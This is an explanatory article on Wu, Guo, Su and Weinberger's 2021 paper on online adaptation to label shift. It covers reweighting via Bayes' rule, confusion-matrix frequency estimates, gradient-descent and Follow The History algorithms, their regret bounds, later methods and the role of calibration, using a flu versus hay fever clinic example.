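# Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift (Wu, Guo, Su and Weinberger, 2021)

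## What goes wrong when label frequencies drift, and what can unlabelled data reveal?

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021), by Ruihan Wu, Chuan Guo, Yi Su and Kilian Weinberger, concerns classifiers, which are machine learning models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It addresses what happens when some classes become more common than they were in the training data and others rarer, and nobody supplies the correct answers from which a classifier already in use could learn this. Wu and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences, and posted the final version in January 2022. Wu, Su and Weinberger were at Cornell University. Guo, who lists Weinberger as a doctoral co-adviser, was at Facebook AI Research and has since moved to OpenAI, his affiliation on *IH-Challenge* (2026).

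### Label shift and covariate shift

Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses patients with either flu or hay fever. The two illnesses share symptoms throughout the year, but which one is far more common depends on the season and on whether there is an outbreak. A model trained on patients from one season will therefore receive a different mix of cases in the next.

This is label shift, in which the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Flu is more common in winter, for example, but flu patients have the same range of symptoms in January as in June. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each class given the input stays fixed.

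Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the practical difference with a pneumonia model whose only recorded symptom is a cough. In ordinary times a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic it is much stronger evidence, because a larger share of the people coughing have the disease. We expect this change under label shift, whereas covariate shift assumes that the probability of pneumonia given a cough stays fixed. Label shift generally suits problems in which the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. A classifier that gave the exact probability of each class for every input would stay correct under covariate shift, but under label shift its probabilities would be wrong as soon as the class frequencies changed.

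The assumption can fail, as when a new strain of flu brings unfamiliar symptoms and so changes the inputs within a class. Lipton and colleagues note that neither kind of shift holds when some unobserved factor affects both the class and the input. To check the assumption, they suggest reweighting the training inputs to match the estimated new frequencies, then testing whether the result resembles the new inputs. If it does not, more than the frequencies has changed.

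### The correction from Bayes' rule

When label shift does hold, the repair is simple. Write q_0[y] for the frequency of class y in the training data and q_t[y] for its frequency at time t. Write Q_0(y|x) for the probability of class y given input x under training conditions, which is the quantity that the base classifier (f_0, the classifier trained before deployment) approximates. Bayes' rule gives the same probability at time t:

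Q_t(y|x) = Q_t(x|y) · q_t[y] / Q_t(x)

Label shift means that Q_t(x|y) = Q_0(x|y), and Bayes' rule for the training data gives Q_0(x|y) = Q_0(y|x) · Q_0(x) / q_0[y]. Substituting the second expression into the first leaves a factor Q_0(x)/Q_t(x), which is the same for every class and so has no effect on their relative sizes. What remains is:

Q_t(y|x) ∝ (q_t[y] / q_0[y]) · Q_0(y|x)

The correction multiplies each class's score by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the scores to sum to one.

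For example, suppose that flu and hay fever each made up half of the training data, but in early summer only 20% of patients have flu and the rest have hay fever. The base classifier gives a new patient a 0.7 probability of flu and 0.3 of hay fever. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of the new label frequency to the old one gives 0.7 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.28 for flu and 0.3 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.48 for hay fever. After rescaling, the probability of flu is 0.28/0.76, or about 0.37, so the diagnosis changes to hay fever. The diagnosis also changes for every other patient whose original flu probability was between 0.5 and 0.8.

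How much this matters depends on how many patients fall in that band. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) trained neural networks on balanced samples from three medical data sets, then tested them on samples where one class had fallen to 20%. Correcting the scores with the true new frequencies raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on diabetes and from 68.0% to 79.1% on liver disorders. On breast cancer, where the uncorrected networks were already 91.3% accurate, accuracy rose only to 92.6%. The formula also requires calibrated scores, meaning that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance, and neural networks' scores are often not calibrated.

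### Estimating the new frequencies from a batch

The correction needs the current label frequencies, q_t, but a clinic that never learns the true diagnoses cannot find these by counting. Most work on the problem before 2021 was offline. It assumed that the frequencies change once and that a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions is available before the model has to make any predictions.

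One offline method, from Saerens and colleagues, uses expectation-maximisation, a general procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, in this case the labels. The method starts from the training frequencies, corrects every score in the batch with the formula above, and averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate of the frequencies. It then corrects the original scores with the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. For example, a classifier trained on balanced data might give five patients flu scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The estimated flu share then falls from 0.50 to 0.40, then to 0.33 and 0.29, and settles near 0.23. Each round makes the observed batch more probable under the estimated frequencies.

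The other method, which Lipton and colleagues developed for modern high-dimensional data, uses only the classifier's predicted classes, not its scores. It relies on the confusion matrix C, whose entry [i, j] is the probability that the base classifier predicts class j when the true class is i. One can measure C on held-out labelled data before deployment, and it stays valid afterwards because label shift doesn't change the distribution of inputs within each class.

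Suppose that the classifier predicts flu for 90% of flu cases and, wrongly, for 20% of hay fever cases. In the new season it predicts flu for 34% of patients. It would be a mistake to read 34% as the flu share, because some of those predictions are false alarms among hay fever patients. If the true share is s, then

0.34 = 0.90 · s + 0.20 · (1 − s)

which gives s = (0.34 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.20. With more than two classes there is one such equation for each class, and solving them together amounts to inverting the confusion matrix.

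Epidemiologists used an antecedent of this method in 1966, though Lipton and colleagues learned of it only after submitting their 2018 paper. Saerens and colleagues had also already called the method the standard procedure. The 2018 paper added a proof that the estimate converges to the true label frequencies, with bounds on its error. Lipton and colleagues also stressed that the method works with inaccurate and badly calibrated classifiers, provided that the confusion matrix has an inverse. They used the estimated frequencies to retrain the classifier, with more weight on the classes that had become common. Wu and colleagues instead leave the trained model as it is and reweight its outputs.

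The early comparison of the two methods is weaker evidence for expectation-maximisation than it appears. On an artificial data set where one class had fallen from 50% to 10%, Saerens and colleagues estimated its share at 14.7% with expectation-maximisation and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. On the diabetes data, where the true share was 20%, the estimates were 24.8% and 31.3%, but on the liver data the confusion matrix came closer. However, they measured the confusion matrix on the training set. A network usually does better on examples it has already seen, so the matrix probably understated the network's errors, which would pull the estimates towards the raw share of predictions. Lipton and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, used held-out data instead. In further tests on the artificial data, the accuracy of the two corrections differed by only 0.3 percentage points on average.

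Researchers are still developing both methods. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts expectation-maximisation to streaming data. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) accounts for the confusion matrix itself being an estimate from limited data. It puts a confidence interval around each entry and each prediction frequency, then derives a range of possible answers instead of a single one. Errors in the matrix matter even in the clinic example. If the true false-alarm rate were 22% instead of 20%, the same 34% rate of flu predictions would imply a flu share of about 18%.

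### An estimate from a single input

A batch is exactly what the clinic does not have. Patients arrive one at a time, each needs a diagnosis on the spot, and by the time a few thousand have come through, the season has changed. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the confusion-matrix calculation to one input at a time. If the base classifier predicts class i for the input x_t, the estimate of the label frequencies is

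q̂_t = (Cᵀ)⁻¹ e_i

where e_i is a list of zeros with a one in position i, and Cᵀ is the confusion matrix with its rows and columns swapped. This is the batch calculation for a batch of one, in which 100% of the predictions fall in class i.

With the clinic's numbers, a prediction of flu gives the estimate (1.14, −0.14), that is, 114% flu and minus 14% hay fever. A prediction of hay fever gives (−0.29, 1.29). Neither is a possible mix of patients. But the classifier predicts flu for 34% of patients and hay fever for the other 66%, and averaging the two estimates in those proportions gives (0.20, 0.80), which matches the true shares of flu and hay fever.

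The estimate of q_t is unbiased, meaning that single values may be far off but they are correct on average. To prove this, the paper first averages e_i over all possible inputs at time t, which gives the vector of prediction frequencies, Cᵀq_t. Multiplying by the inverse of Cᵀ then gives q_t. The proof doesn't require label frequencies to stay the same from one patient to the next, so each estimate is unbiased for its own moment even while q_t drifts. The estimates do depend on an accurate confusion matrix C. The paper's theory assumes full knowledge of the training distribution, but in practice Wu and colleagues measure C on a large labelled hold-out set.

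Estimates from single patients have high variance. In the clinic example, the estimated flu share is either 1.14 or −0.29, with a standard deviation of about 0.68 around a true value of 0.20. Averaging over 100 patients reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07, and averaging over 1,000 reduces it to about 0.02. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, point out that the single estimates are useless for tracking the frequencies directly, because the total squared error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Some form of averaging is therefore unavoidable, but an average over many past patients reflects past frequencies, which may no longer hold. Lipton and colleagues had already named this trade-off between noise and staleness when they listed streaming data as future work.

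A worse classifier also makes the estimate less precise. If it predicted flu for 60% of flu cases and 50% of hay fever cases, a single flu prediction would give the estimate (5, −4), and the clinic would need roughly 55 times as many patients for the same precision. If the two rates were equal, the predictions would carry no information about the mix of patients, the calculation would divide by zero, and the confusion matrix C would have no inverse. Baby and colleagues express this through the smallest singular value of C, which is zero when C has no inverse. Their version of the estimate uses the classifier's scores instead of its predicted class, and its variance is at most one divided by the square of that singular value.

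In most applications, the confusion matrix can easily meet the requirement of being invertible. It is enough that the classifier recognises every class more than half of the time, and developers can check the matrix before deployment. The matrix is not invertible if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart or never predicts one of them. For such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes, which loses the separate frequencies of the merged classes but still allows accurate estimates for the others.

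### The online protocol and static regret

Wu and colleagues formalise the clinic's situation as a repeated cycle. At each time step t, a new input x_t is drawn from a distribution with label frequencies q_t. The learner (the adaptation algorithm and its classifier) predicts a class, then updates the classifier for the next step using only the base classifier, the labelled data from before deployment and the unlabelled inputs so far. It never receives the true label or any signal that a prediction was wrong.

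The Bayes correction shows that only the class weights need to change under label shift, so Wu et al. restrict the update to a reweighting vector p, the label frequencies that the learner currently assumes. The adapted classifier multiplies each class score by p[y]/q_0[y] and picks the class with the largest result.

To judge such a learner one needs a measure of loss, and the paper uses the expected share of wrong predictions. For a reweighting vector p and label frequencies q_t, this is

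ℓ(p; q_t) = Σ_i q_t[i] · (1 − C_p[i, i])

where C_p is the confusion matrix of the classifier reweighted by p. Each class contributes its error rate in proportion to its frequency. The clinic's base classifier misses 10% of flu cases and 20% of hay fever cases, so it errs on 15% of patients when the classes are balanced and on 18% when flu falls to a fifth. When flu rises to four fifths the error drops to 12%, even though the scores are then just as much in need of correction. The error rates within each class do not change under label shift, so q_t is the only unknown in the formula, and the one-input estimate can stand in for it. This is how the authors can estimate a loss that nobody observes.

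They then compare the learner with a benchmark. Static regret is the learner's average loss over T time steps minus the average loss of the best single reweighting vector, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout:

Regret = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ(p_t; q_t) − min_p (1/T) Σ_t ℓ(p; q_t)

A regret close to zero means that the learner did about as well as the best single correction chosen with full knowledge of the shift. How demanding this benchmark is depends on the shift. If flu makes up 20% of patients all year, the benchmark is the ideal correction. If flu makes up 20% of patients for half the year and 80% for the other half, the average is 50/50, the same as in training. Because the loss is linear in the label frequencies, the best fixed correction is the one that suits this average. If the base classifier's scores are accurate, that correction changes nothing, and a model that never adapted would have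 zero regret. Baby and colleagues consider the fixed benchmark a poor fit for label frequencies that keep changing, so they measure dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best choice at each time step.

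## How do the algorithms learn without labels, and what do they guarantee?

In online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, a learner makes a choice, observes the resulting loss, and then chooses again. A clinic that never learns the true diagnoses cannot observe its loss, but Wu and colleagues show that it can estimate the loss and use the estimates in standard online learning algorithms.

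### Estimating the loss

The error formula for a reweighted classifier holds for any classifier f. In vector form, it is

ℓ(f; q_t) = ⟨1 − diag(C_f), q_t⟩

Here 1 − diag(C_f) lists the error rate for each class, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The error rates stay fixed, so the loss is linear in q_t, which is why noisy estimates are good enough. Averaging a linear function over many noisy inputs gives the same result as applying it to their average, so replacing q_t with the single-input estimate q̂_t gives a loss estimate that is also correct on average. The noise would not cancel out if the loss depended on the square of q_t.

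The clinic's base classifier misclassifies 18% of patients when a fifth of them have flu. After a flu prediction, the frequency estimate is (1.14, −0.14), which gives an estimated error of 8.6%. After a hay fever prediction, the estimated error is 22.9%. Weighted by how often each prediction occurs (34% and 66%), the two estimates average to the true error of 18%.

In the same way, the clinic can score classifiers that it is not using. Suppose a reweighted version would miss 30% of flu cases and 8% of hay fever cases. Its estimated error is 33.1% after a flu prediction and 1.7% after a hay fever prediction, and these estimates average to the true error of 12.4% across patients. Each patient thus provides a rough estimate of the loss for every reweighting vector.

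The gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, is also linear in q_t. It equals Jᵀq_t, where J is a table of how each class's error rate changes with each weight. Replacing q_t with q̂_t again gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the learner fixed its weights before seeing the current input. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (Wu, Datta and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee can fail if the learner has already used that input to change the model.

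### Online gradient descent

Online gradient descent (OGD), which later papers call ROGD in this version, starts from the base classifier. After each input it moves the reweighting vector a small step against the estimated gradient:

p_{t+1} = Proj(p_t − η · Jᵀq̂_t), with η = √(2/T) / L

T is the total number of inputs, which the learner must know in advance, and L is the maximum possible length of the estimated gradient. In their experiments, Wu et al. approximated L by taking the maximum over 100 random reweighting vectors and all classes. A step can produce negative weights or weights that do not sum to one, so Proj replaces the result with the nearest point in the probability simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one.

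Suppose that, near equal weights, moving 0.01 of weight from hay fever to flu lowers the clinic's flu error rate by 0.3 percentage points and raises its hay fever error rate by the same amount. The estimated slope of the loss is then −0.39 after a flu prediction, which raises the flu weight, and 0.47 after a hay fever prediction, which lowers it. When 34% of predictions are flu, the average slope is 0.18, so the flu weight drifts down, as it should when flu has become rare. Each step is at most √(2/T) long, or about 0.0045 for T = 100,000, so moving all the weight from flu to hay fever would take at least √T steps, or about 316 patients.

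J is difficult to compute in practice. For example, a crude classifier trained on balanced data might give every patient a flu score of either 0.7 or 0.3, with the higher score going to 70% of flu patients and 30% of hay fever patients. Suppose 60% of current patients have flu. If the flu weight is below 0.3, the classifier diagnoses everyone with hay fever, and the error is 60%. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it diagnoses flu only in patients with the higher score, and the error is 30%. Above 0.7, it diagnoses everyone with flu, and the error is 40%. The error is therefore a step function of the weight, flat except for jumps at 0.3 and 0.7.

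A classifier's error on a finite held-out data set changes in steps, usually many small ones, because a tiny change in the weights rarely changes a prediction. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so OGD would not update the weights. One remedy is the finite difference method, which raises and lowers each weight by a small amount and divides the difference between the two errors by the distance between the two weight values. Wu and colleagues combine estimates from several such distances and average over nearby points to make the result more stable.

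The other remedy replaces the error with a smooth surrogate loss, the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong classes. A flu patient with a reweighted flu score of 0.7 then adds 0.3 to the loss instead of 0. The surrogate is also linear in q_t, so it can still be estimated without bias. Wu and colleagues prove that minimising it gives the best predictions if the classifier can produce any scores, but reweighting limits which scores are possible. In the crude example, the surrogate is lowest at a flu weight of about 0.83, where the error is 40%, although 30% is achievable. Still, the surrogate did better than finite differences in the paper's simulations.

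### Follow The History

Follow The Leader, a classical online algorithm, here chooses the reweighting vector with the lowest average estimated loss over all past inputs. Because the loss is linear in the label frequencies, this is the vector p that minimises ℓ(p; q̄), where q̄ is the average of all past estimates of those frequencies. Finding it requires a new optimisation, with many gradient computations, after every input.

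Follow The History (FTH) skips the optimisation and sets p_{t+1} = q̄. If the base classifier gave exact class probabilities, Bayes' rule would make q̄ the best reweighting vector. FTH needs no gradient, step size or advance knowledge of T. But q̄ weights every past patient equally, so after 10,000 patients a new one moves the average by only about a ten-thousandth of the gap between the new estimate and the old average. FTH therefore adapts slowly when the season changes.

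The fixed-window variant (FTFWH) averages only the last w estimates. A longer window makes the average less noisy but slower to reflect a change in the label frequencies. Wu and colleagues treat the variant as a heuristic and prove no bound for it. The best window depends on how fast the frequencies are changing, which is unknown. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for noisy sequences in general. Its method uses wavelets to split a sequence into patterns at different time scales, then shrinks the small components that are probably noise. It estimates the latest value with near-optimal error and does not need the rate of change as an input.

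### The regret bounds

For OGD, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected average static regret is at most

L · √(2/T)

At T = 100,000, this bound is about 0.0045 L. If L is 1, OGD's error is at most 0.45 percentage points above that of the best fixed reweighting vector, however the label frequencies change. The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable and convex in p and that L is finite.

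The proof follows the standard argument for gradient descent. Let p be any fixed reweighting vector and g_t the estimated gradient. Convexity means that the learner's excess loss over p at time t is at most (p_t − p) · ∇ℓ(p_t; q_t), and since g_t is unbiased, it can replace the true gradient in expectation. Projection never increases the distance to a point inside the simplex, so

‖p_{t+1} − p‖² ≤ ‖p_t − p‖² − 2η(p_t − p) · g_t + η²‖g_t‖²

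Whenever the learner does worse than p, its next step tends to bring it closer to p. When we sum over all time steps, the squared distances cancel except for the first and last, and the squared distance between two points in the simplex is at most 2. The average regret is therefore at most 1/(ηT) + ηL²/2. The first term bounds the regret from starting in the wrong place and taking small steps, and the second bounds the regret from noise when steps are large. The chosen η makes the two terms equal.

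If the confusion matrix is nearly singular, meaning close to having no inverse, the estimates q̂_t become very large, which raises L and weakens the guarantee. With the weaker classifier from the earlier example, which predicts flu for 60% of flu cases and 50% of hay fever cases, the estimated gradients would be seven times as long for the same J. The clinic would then need 49 times as many patients for the same bound. At T = 100,000, the bound is uninformative once L exceeds about 224, because it is then above 100%.

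FTH's bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2M/T⁷, where M is the number of classes:

2L · ln T / T + 4Lc · √(M ln T / T)

In this formula, L is the largest gradient length for genuine label frequencies, and c is twice the largest absolute entry of the inverse confusion matrix. The proof shows that the average estimate stays close to the average of the true frequencies, which changes by at most 2/t at step t. It assumes that L is finite and that the true frequencies are the best reweighting vector, but it does not require convexity. Imperfect calibration adds an error term.

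The paper gives both algorithms a rate of 1/√T, but FTH's bound is slightly weaker, of order √(ln T / T). The difference in constants matters more. For ten classes, T = 100,000 and a nearly perfect classifier, where the two definitions of L almost coincide, FTH's bound is about 0.27 L, roughly 60 times OGD's. The printed theorem also omits a factor of 1/T before the comparator's sum, so it subtracts a total loss from an average one. The derivation in the appendix shows that the factor belongs there.

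### Is the loss convex?

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Wu and colleagues tested whether the loss meets this condition halfway between random pairs of reweighting vectors, using random label frequencies. It did in 99.5% of 10,000 cases for a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The violations were small, and Wu and colleagues attribute them to error in estimating the loss. They report similar results for a larger network and a second image data set.

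Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, object that the convexity assumption can hardly be satisfied, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score (an arg max), so its predictions flip abruptly as the weights change. The crude classifier's loss is indeed not convex. Its errors at flu weights of 0.1 and 0.4 are 60% and 30%, so a convex loss would be at most 45% at the midpoint, 0.25, but the error there is still 60%. The loss also jumps, so it is not differentiable. With a small finite difference, OGD would stay at a weight of 0.2, although a weight of 0.5 would halve the error.

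The surrogate loss removes the jumps, but it isn't guaranteed to be convex. Bai and colleagues point out that convexity is hard to establish because the reweighted scores are rescaled to sum to one. In the crude example with only 10% flu patients, the surrogate is 0.100 at a flu weight of 0 and 0.232 at 0.2. If it were convex, its value at 0.1 would be at most the average of those two, 0.166, but it is 0.168.

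The convexity assumption can easily fail in theory, but it held in 99.5% of random tests because a confident network gives most inputs scores near 0 or 1. As the weight of a class rises from zero, the error rate for that class falls steeply and then levels off, which is close to a convex shape. The test therefore supports approximate convexity for good image classifiers, but not the theorem's assumption, which must hold for every pair of vectors and all label frequencies. Wu and colleagues named a weaker form of convexity as future work. Without the assumption, OGD still runs, but its bound is no longer proven.

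### A benchmark that moves

Even a valid bound on static regret may guarantee little under drift. Suppose 20% of patients have flu in the first half of the year and 80% in the second. A model that never adapts can have zero static regret, yet with the crude classifier it errs on 30% of patients. A learner that knew the current frequencies would err on only 20%, by diagnosing hay fever in everyone in the first half and flu in everyone in the second.

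Dynamic regret counts this difference of 10 percentage points. Later papers add it up over time instead of averaging it:

Σ_t ℓ(p_t; q_t) − Σ_t min_p ℓ(p; q_t)

No algorithm can keep this small if the frequencies jump arbitrarily at every step, so the bounds depend on the total drift

V_T = Σ_{t≥2} ‖q_t − q_{t−1}‖₁

which adds up the absolute changes in all class frequencies. A move from 20% to 80% flu contributes 1.2, whether it happens overnight or steadily over three months.

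The best possible rate for cumulative dynamic regret is of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), or (V_T/T)^(1/3) per input, unless the drift is so small that an ordinary √T term dominates. A moving average illustrates the source of this rate. Averaging over a window of w inputs leaves noise of about 1/√w and a lag error of about w · V_T/T, which are roughly equal when w is about (T/V_T)^(2/3). Ignoring constants, for 100,000 patients and a single change of season, the window is about 1,900 patients and the error per patient is about 0.02. If the season changed every 100 patients, the window would shrink to 19 and the error would rise to 0.23. It is difficult to achieve this rate without knowing V_T.

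### ATLAS and FLH-FTL

Bai and colleagues update the model's parameters instead of reweighting. Wu, Datta and colleagues class this as a last-layer method, since it adjusts the final linear layer of a network and leaves the earlier layers fixed. The method computes a convex surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, for each class on stored labelled data, then weights these losses by the estimated current class frequencies. Negative frequency estimates can make the weighted loss non-convex for a single input, but its expectation is convex, which is enough for the proof. Gradient descent on this loss has the same √T rate for cumulative static regret as OGD, without the disputed assumption.

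The best step size for dynamic regret is proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3), which nobody knows in advance. The ATLAS algorithm therefore runs several copies of gradient descent, each with double the step size of the last. Ten copies are enough for T = 100,000. ATLAS averages their parameters, giving more weight to copies with a lower estimated loss so far, and achieves the optimal regret rate. A variant, ATLAS-ADA, also uses past data to guess the next label frequencies, which improves the bound when the drift follows a pattern such as a seasonal cycle.

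Baby and colleagues keep the reweighting but don't optimise the classification loss. They treat the single-input estimates as noisy measurements of q_t and pass them to an online regression algorithm that tracks q_t as it changes. Their main choice, FLH-FTL, maintains running averages with different starting times and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted best. This in effect lengthens the averaging window when q_t is stable and shortens it after a change.

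If the loss changes by at most G per unit of change in the reweighting vector, the classifier's dynamic regret is at most G times the sum of the tracking errors. Online regression keeps the sum of squared tracking errors to order T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the errors is at most of order T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3), again up to logarithmic factors. Baby and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

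Both methods still assume label shift and an invertible confusion matrix that the learner knows exactly. ATLAS also needs the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which holds for a linear layer but not for decision trees or for retraining a whole network. Its guarantee applies to the surrogate loss, not the error rate.

FLH-FTL works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, but its theory is more restrictive. As an example for their loss, Baby and colleagues give a classifier that draws its prediction at random according to the reweighted scores. This smooths out the jumps of the arg max but causes more mistakes: on balanced data the crude classifier would err on 42% of patients instead of 30%. Their benchmark is the classifier reweighted with the true frequencies, which is the best choice only if the base classifier is well calibrated. They also treat the confusion matrix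 as exact only for T up to the order of √N, where N is the number of labelled examples. Taken literally, this would require on the order of ten billion labelled cases for 100,000 patients.

### Limits of adapting without labels

Recent theory covers test-time adaptation, the wider practice of updating a model on the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. Dynamic regret can hide a long run of mistakes after each change in an acceptable total. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore ask how long a model takes to recover after a shift. They consider algorithms that follow the gradient of a proxy loss, which stands in for the unobserved error. When the proxy is perfectly aligned with the true loss, the recovery time is at least of order

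C_φ / (B · α² · ε)

where B is the number of inputs per step, α is the strength of the proxy's signal, ε is the tolerated excess loss, and C_φ measures how strongly successive inputs depend on one another. Halving the tolerated loss doubles the minimum recovery time.

If the proxy is misaligned, Zhou and colleagues' recovery guarantee covers only targets above a certain error floor. Under exact label shift with a known confusion matrix, the estimated gradient is unbiased, which corresponds to perfect alignment. Errors in the matrix, or symptoms that change within a class, would cause misalignment.

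Unlabelled data may not reveal which correction to make. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that if two equally likely situations produce the same evidence but require different actions, any rule for choosing an action errs at least half the time. Their example has two bell-shaped classes centred at −2 and 2, separated by a threshold at 0. Suppose the average input rises to 1. If every input has moved up by 1, the threshold should also move up to 1. If the upper class has grown to 75% of the data, which is label shift, the threshold should move down, to about −0.27 when each class has a standard deviation of 1. The average alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but the full distribution of inputs can.

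The confusion-matrix estimate has the same weakness because it uses only the predicted classes. The classifier predicts flu for 34% of the clinic's patients, which implies a flu share of 20% under label shift. But it would predict flu at the same rate if half the patients still had flu and a new strain had cut its detection rate from 90% to 48%. All the algorithms above would then reduce the weight on flu, and the clinic would miss even more cases.

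## Why does the method need calibrated confidence?

The Bayes correction needs calibrated scores, meaning that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance. A classifier can be very accurate without being calibrated. In 2017, Guo and Weinberger, who later co-wrote the label shift paper, helped show that neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. They tested both on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

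To put a number on such gaps, they used expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a classifier makes half its predictions with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and makes the other half with 65% confidence and gets 61% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 4 percentage points, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 7%. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

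Guo and colleagues traced the problem to training, which rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. They also found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, but did not claim to have shown the cause.

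Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's final scores z (its logits) by a single number T before converting them to probabilities:

s[i] = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Developers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a held-out data set. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Because T is the same for every class, it doesn't change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

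*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated, so overconfidence did not keep growing with each generation of networks.

### What reweighting assumes about the scores

Let s be the full list of scores that the base classifier gives an input. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, point out that under label shift anything computed from the input, including s, keeps its distribution within each class. Bayes' rule therefore works for s just as it does for x:

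Q_t(y|s) ∝ (q_t[y] / q_0[y]) · Q_0(y|s)

If the full list of scores is calibrated on the training data, then Q_0(y|s) = s[y], and the right-hand side is the reweighted score. Setting p = q_t then produces the correct probabilities given s, and no other rule that uses only s can make fewer errors.

A classifier can be calibrated without being accurate. The crude classifier from the previous section gives every patient a flu score of 0.7 or 0.3. In balanced data, 70% of the patients with the higher score have flu, so it is calibrated, although it misdiagnoses 30% of patients. When flu falls to 20% of patients, setting p = q_t makes it diagnose everyone with hay fever, which is the best it can do.

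Reweighting does not correct an overconfident classifier's predictions enough. The earlier patient's flu probability was 0.7 in balanced data and should become 0.37 when flu falls to 20%. If the network's logits are twice as large as they should be, it outputs 0.845 instead of 0.7. Reweighting then gives 0.845 × 0.4 = 0.338 for flu and 0.155 × 1.6 = 0.248 for hay fever, which rescales to a flu probability of 0.58. The diagnosis stays at flu when it should change to hay fever. The same error occurs for every patient whose true flu probability in balanced data was between 0.67 and 0.80. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would turn 0.845 back into 0.7. This would correct these patients' diagnoses after reweighting, even though it changes none of the base classifier's diagnoses.

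A different reweighting vector could also fix these diagnoses. With the inflated scores, a flu weight of 1/17 (about 0.06) gives every patient the right diagnosis, but the true flu frequency of 0.20 does not. OGD searches for the weights with the lowest estimated error, so in principle it can find this weight and correct for the overconfidence. FTH cannot, because it always uses its estimate of the label frequencies as the weights. Temperature scaling does not change that estimate, because the estimate depends only on the predicted classes, which stay the same.

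### Symmetric optimality

Wu and colleagues calibrate their base classifiers with temperature scaling. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they set aside two fifths of the original training images and use them both to fit the temperature T and to measure the confusion matrix.

FTH's theory assumes that, for any label frequencies q, the best reweighting vector is within a distance δ of q. Wu et al. call this assumption symmetric optimality.

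‖q − argmin_p ℓ(p; q)‖₂ ≤ δ

Wu et al. motivate the method with a Bayes optimal base classifier, which makes the fewest errors any model can, and add that the reasoning holds approximately for accurate, well-calibrated networks. By the argument above, calibration of the full list of scores is enough. In the overconfident example, the distance between (0.20, 0.80) and (0.06, 0.94) is about 0.20.

When the gap is not zero, FTH's regret bound has an extra term equal to 3L times the average gap, where the gap is measured at the running averages of the true label frequencies. This term does not shrink as more inputs arrive. If L is 1, an average gap of 0.005 allows 1.5 percentage points of additional error, and an average gap of 0.20 allows 60 points, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

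To test the assumption, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 random frequency vectors, used gradient methods to search for the best reweighting vector for each, and measured the distance between the two. They did this for two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For the calibrated networks, more than half of the distances were below 0.005. The uncalibrated networks had many more large distances.

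This is good evidence that temperature scaling brings the best weights closer to the label frequencies. It is weaker evidence about the bound, which depends on the average gap, because the average could be much larger than the median of under 0.005. The gap is also an imperfect measure of harm. With the crude classifier and 60% flu, every flu weight between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the same 30% error. A search could therefore return 0.35, producing a gap of about 0.35, even though a weight of 0.60 gives the same error.

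### Calibration for every class

Reweighting needs a stronger kind of calibration than Guo and colleagues measured. Their expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the confidence in the predicted class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes this kind of calibration from classwise calibration, which covers each class's score separately, and complete calibration, which covers the full list of scores.

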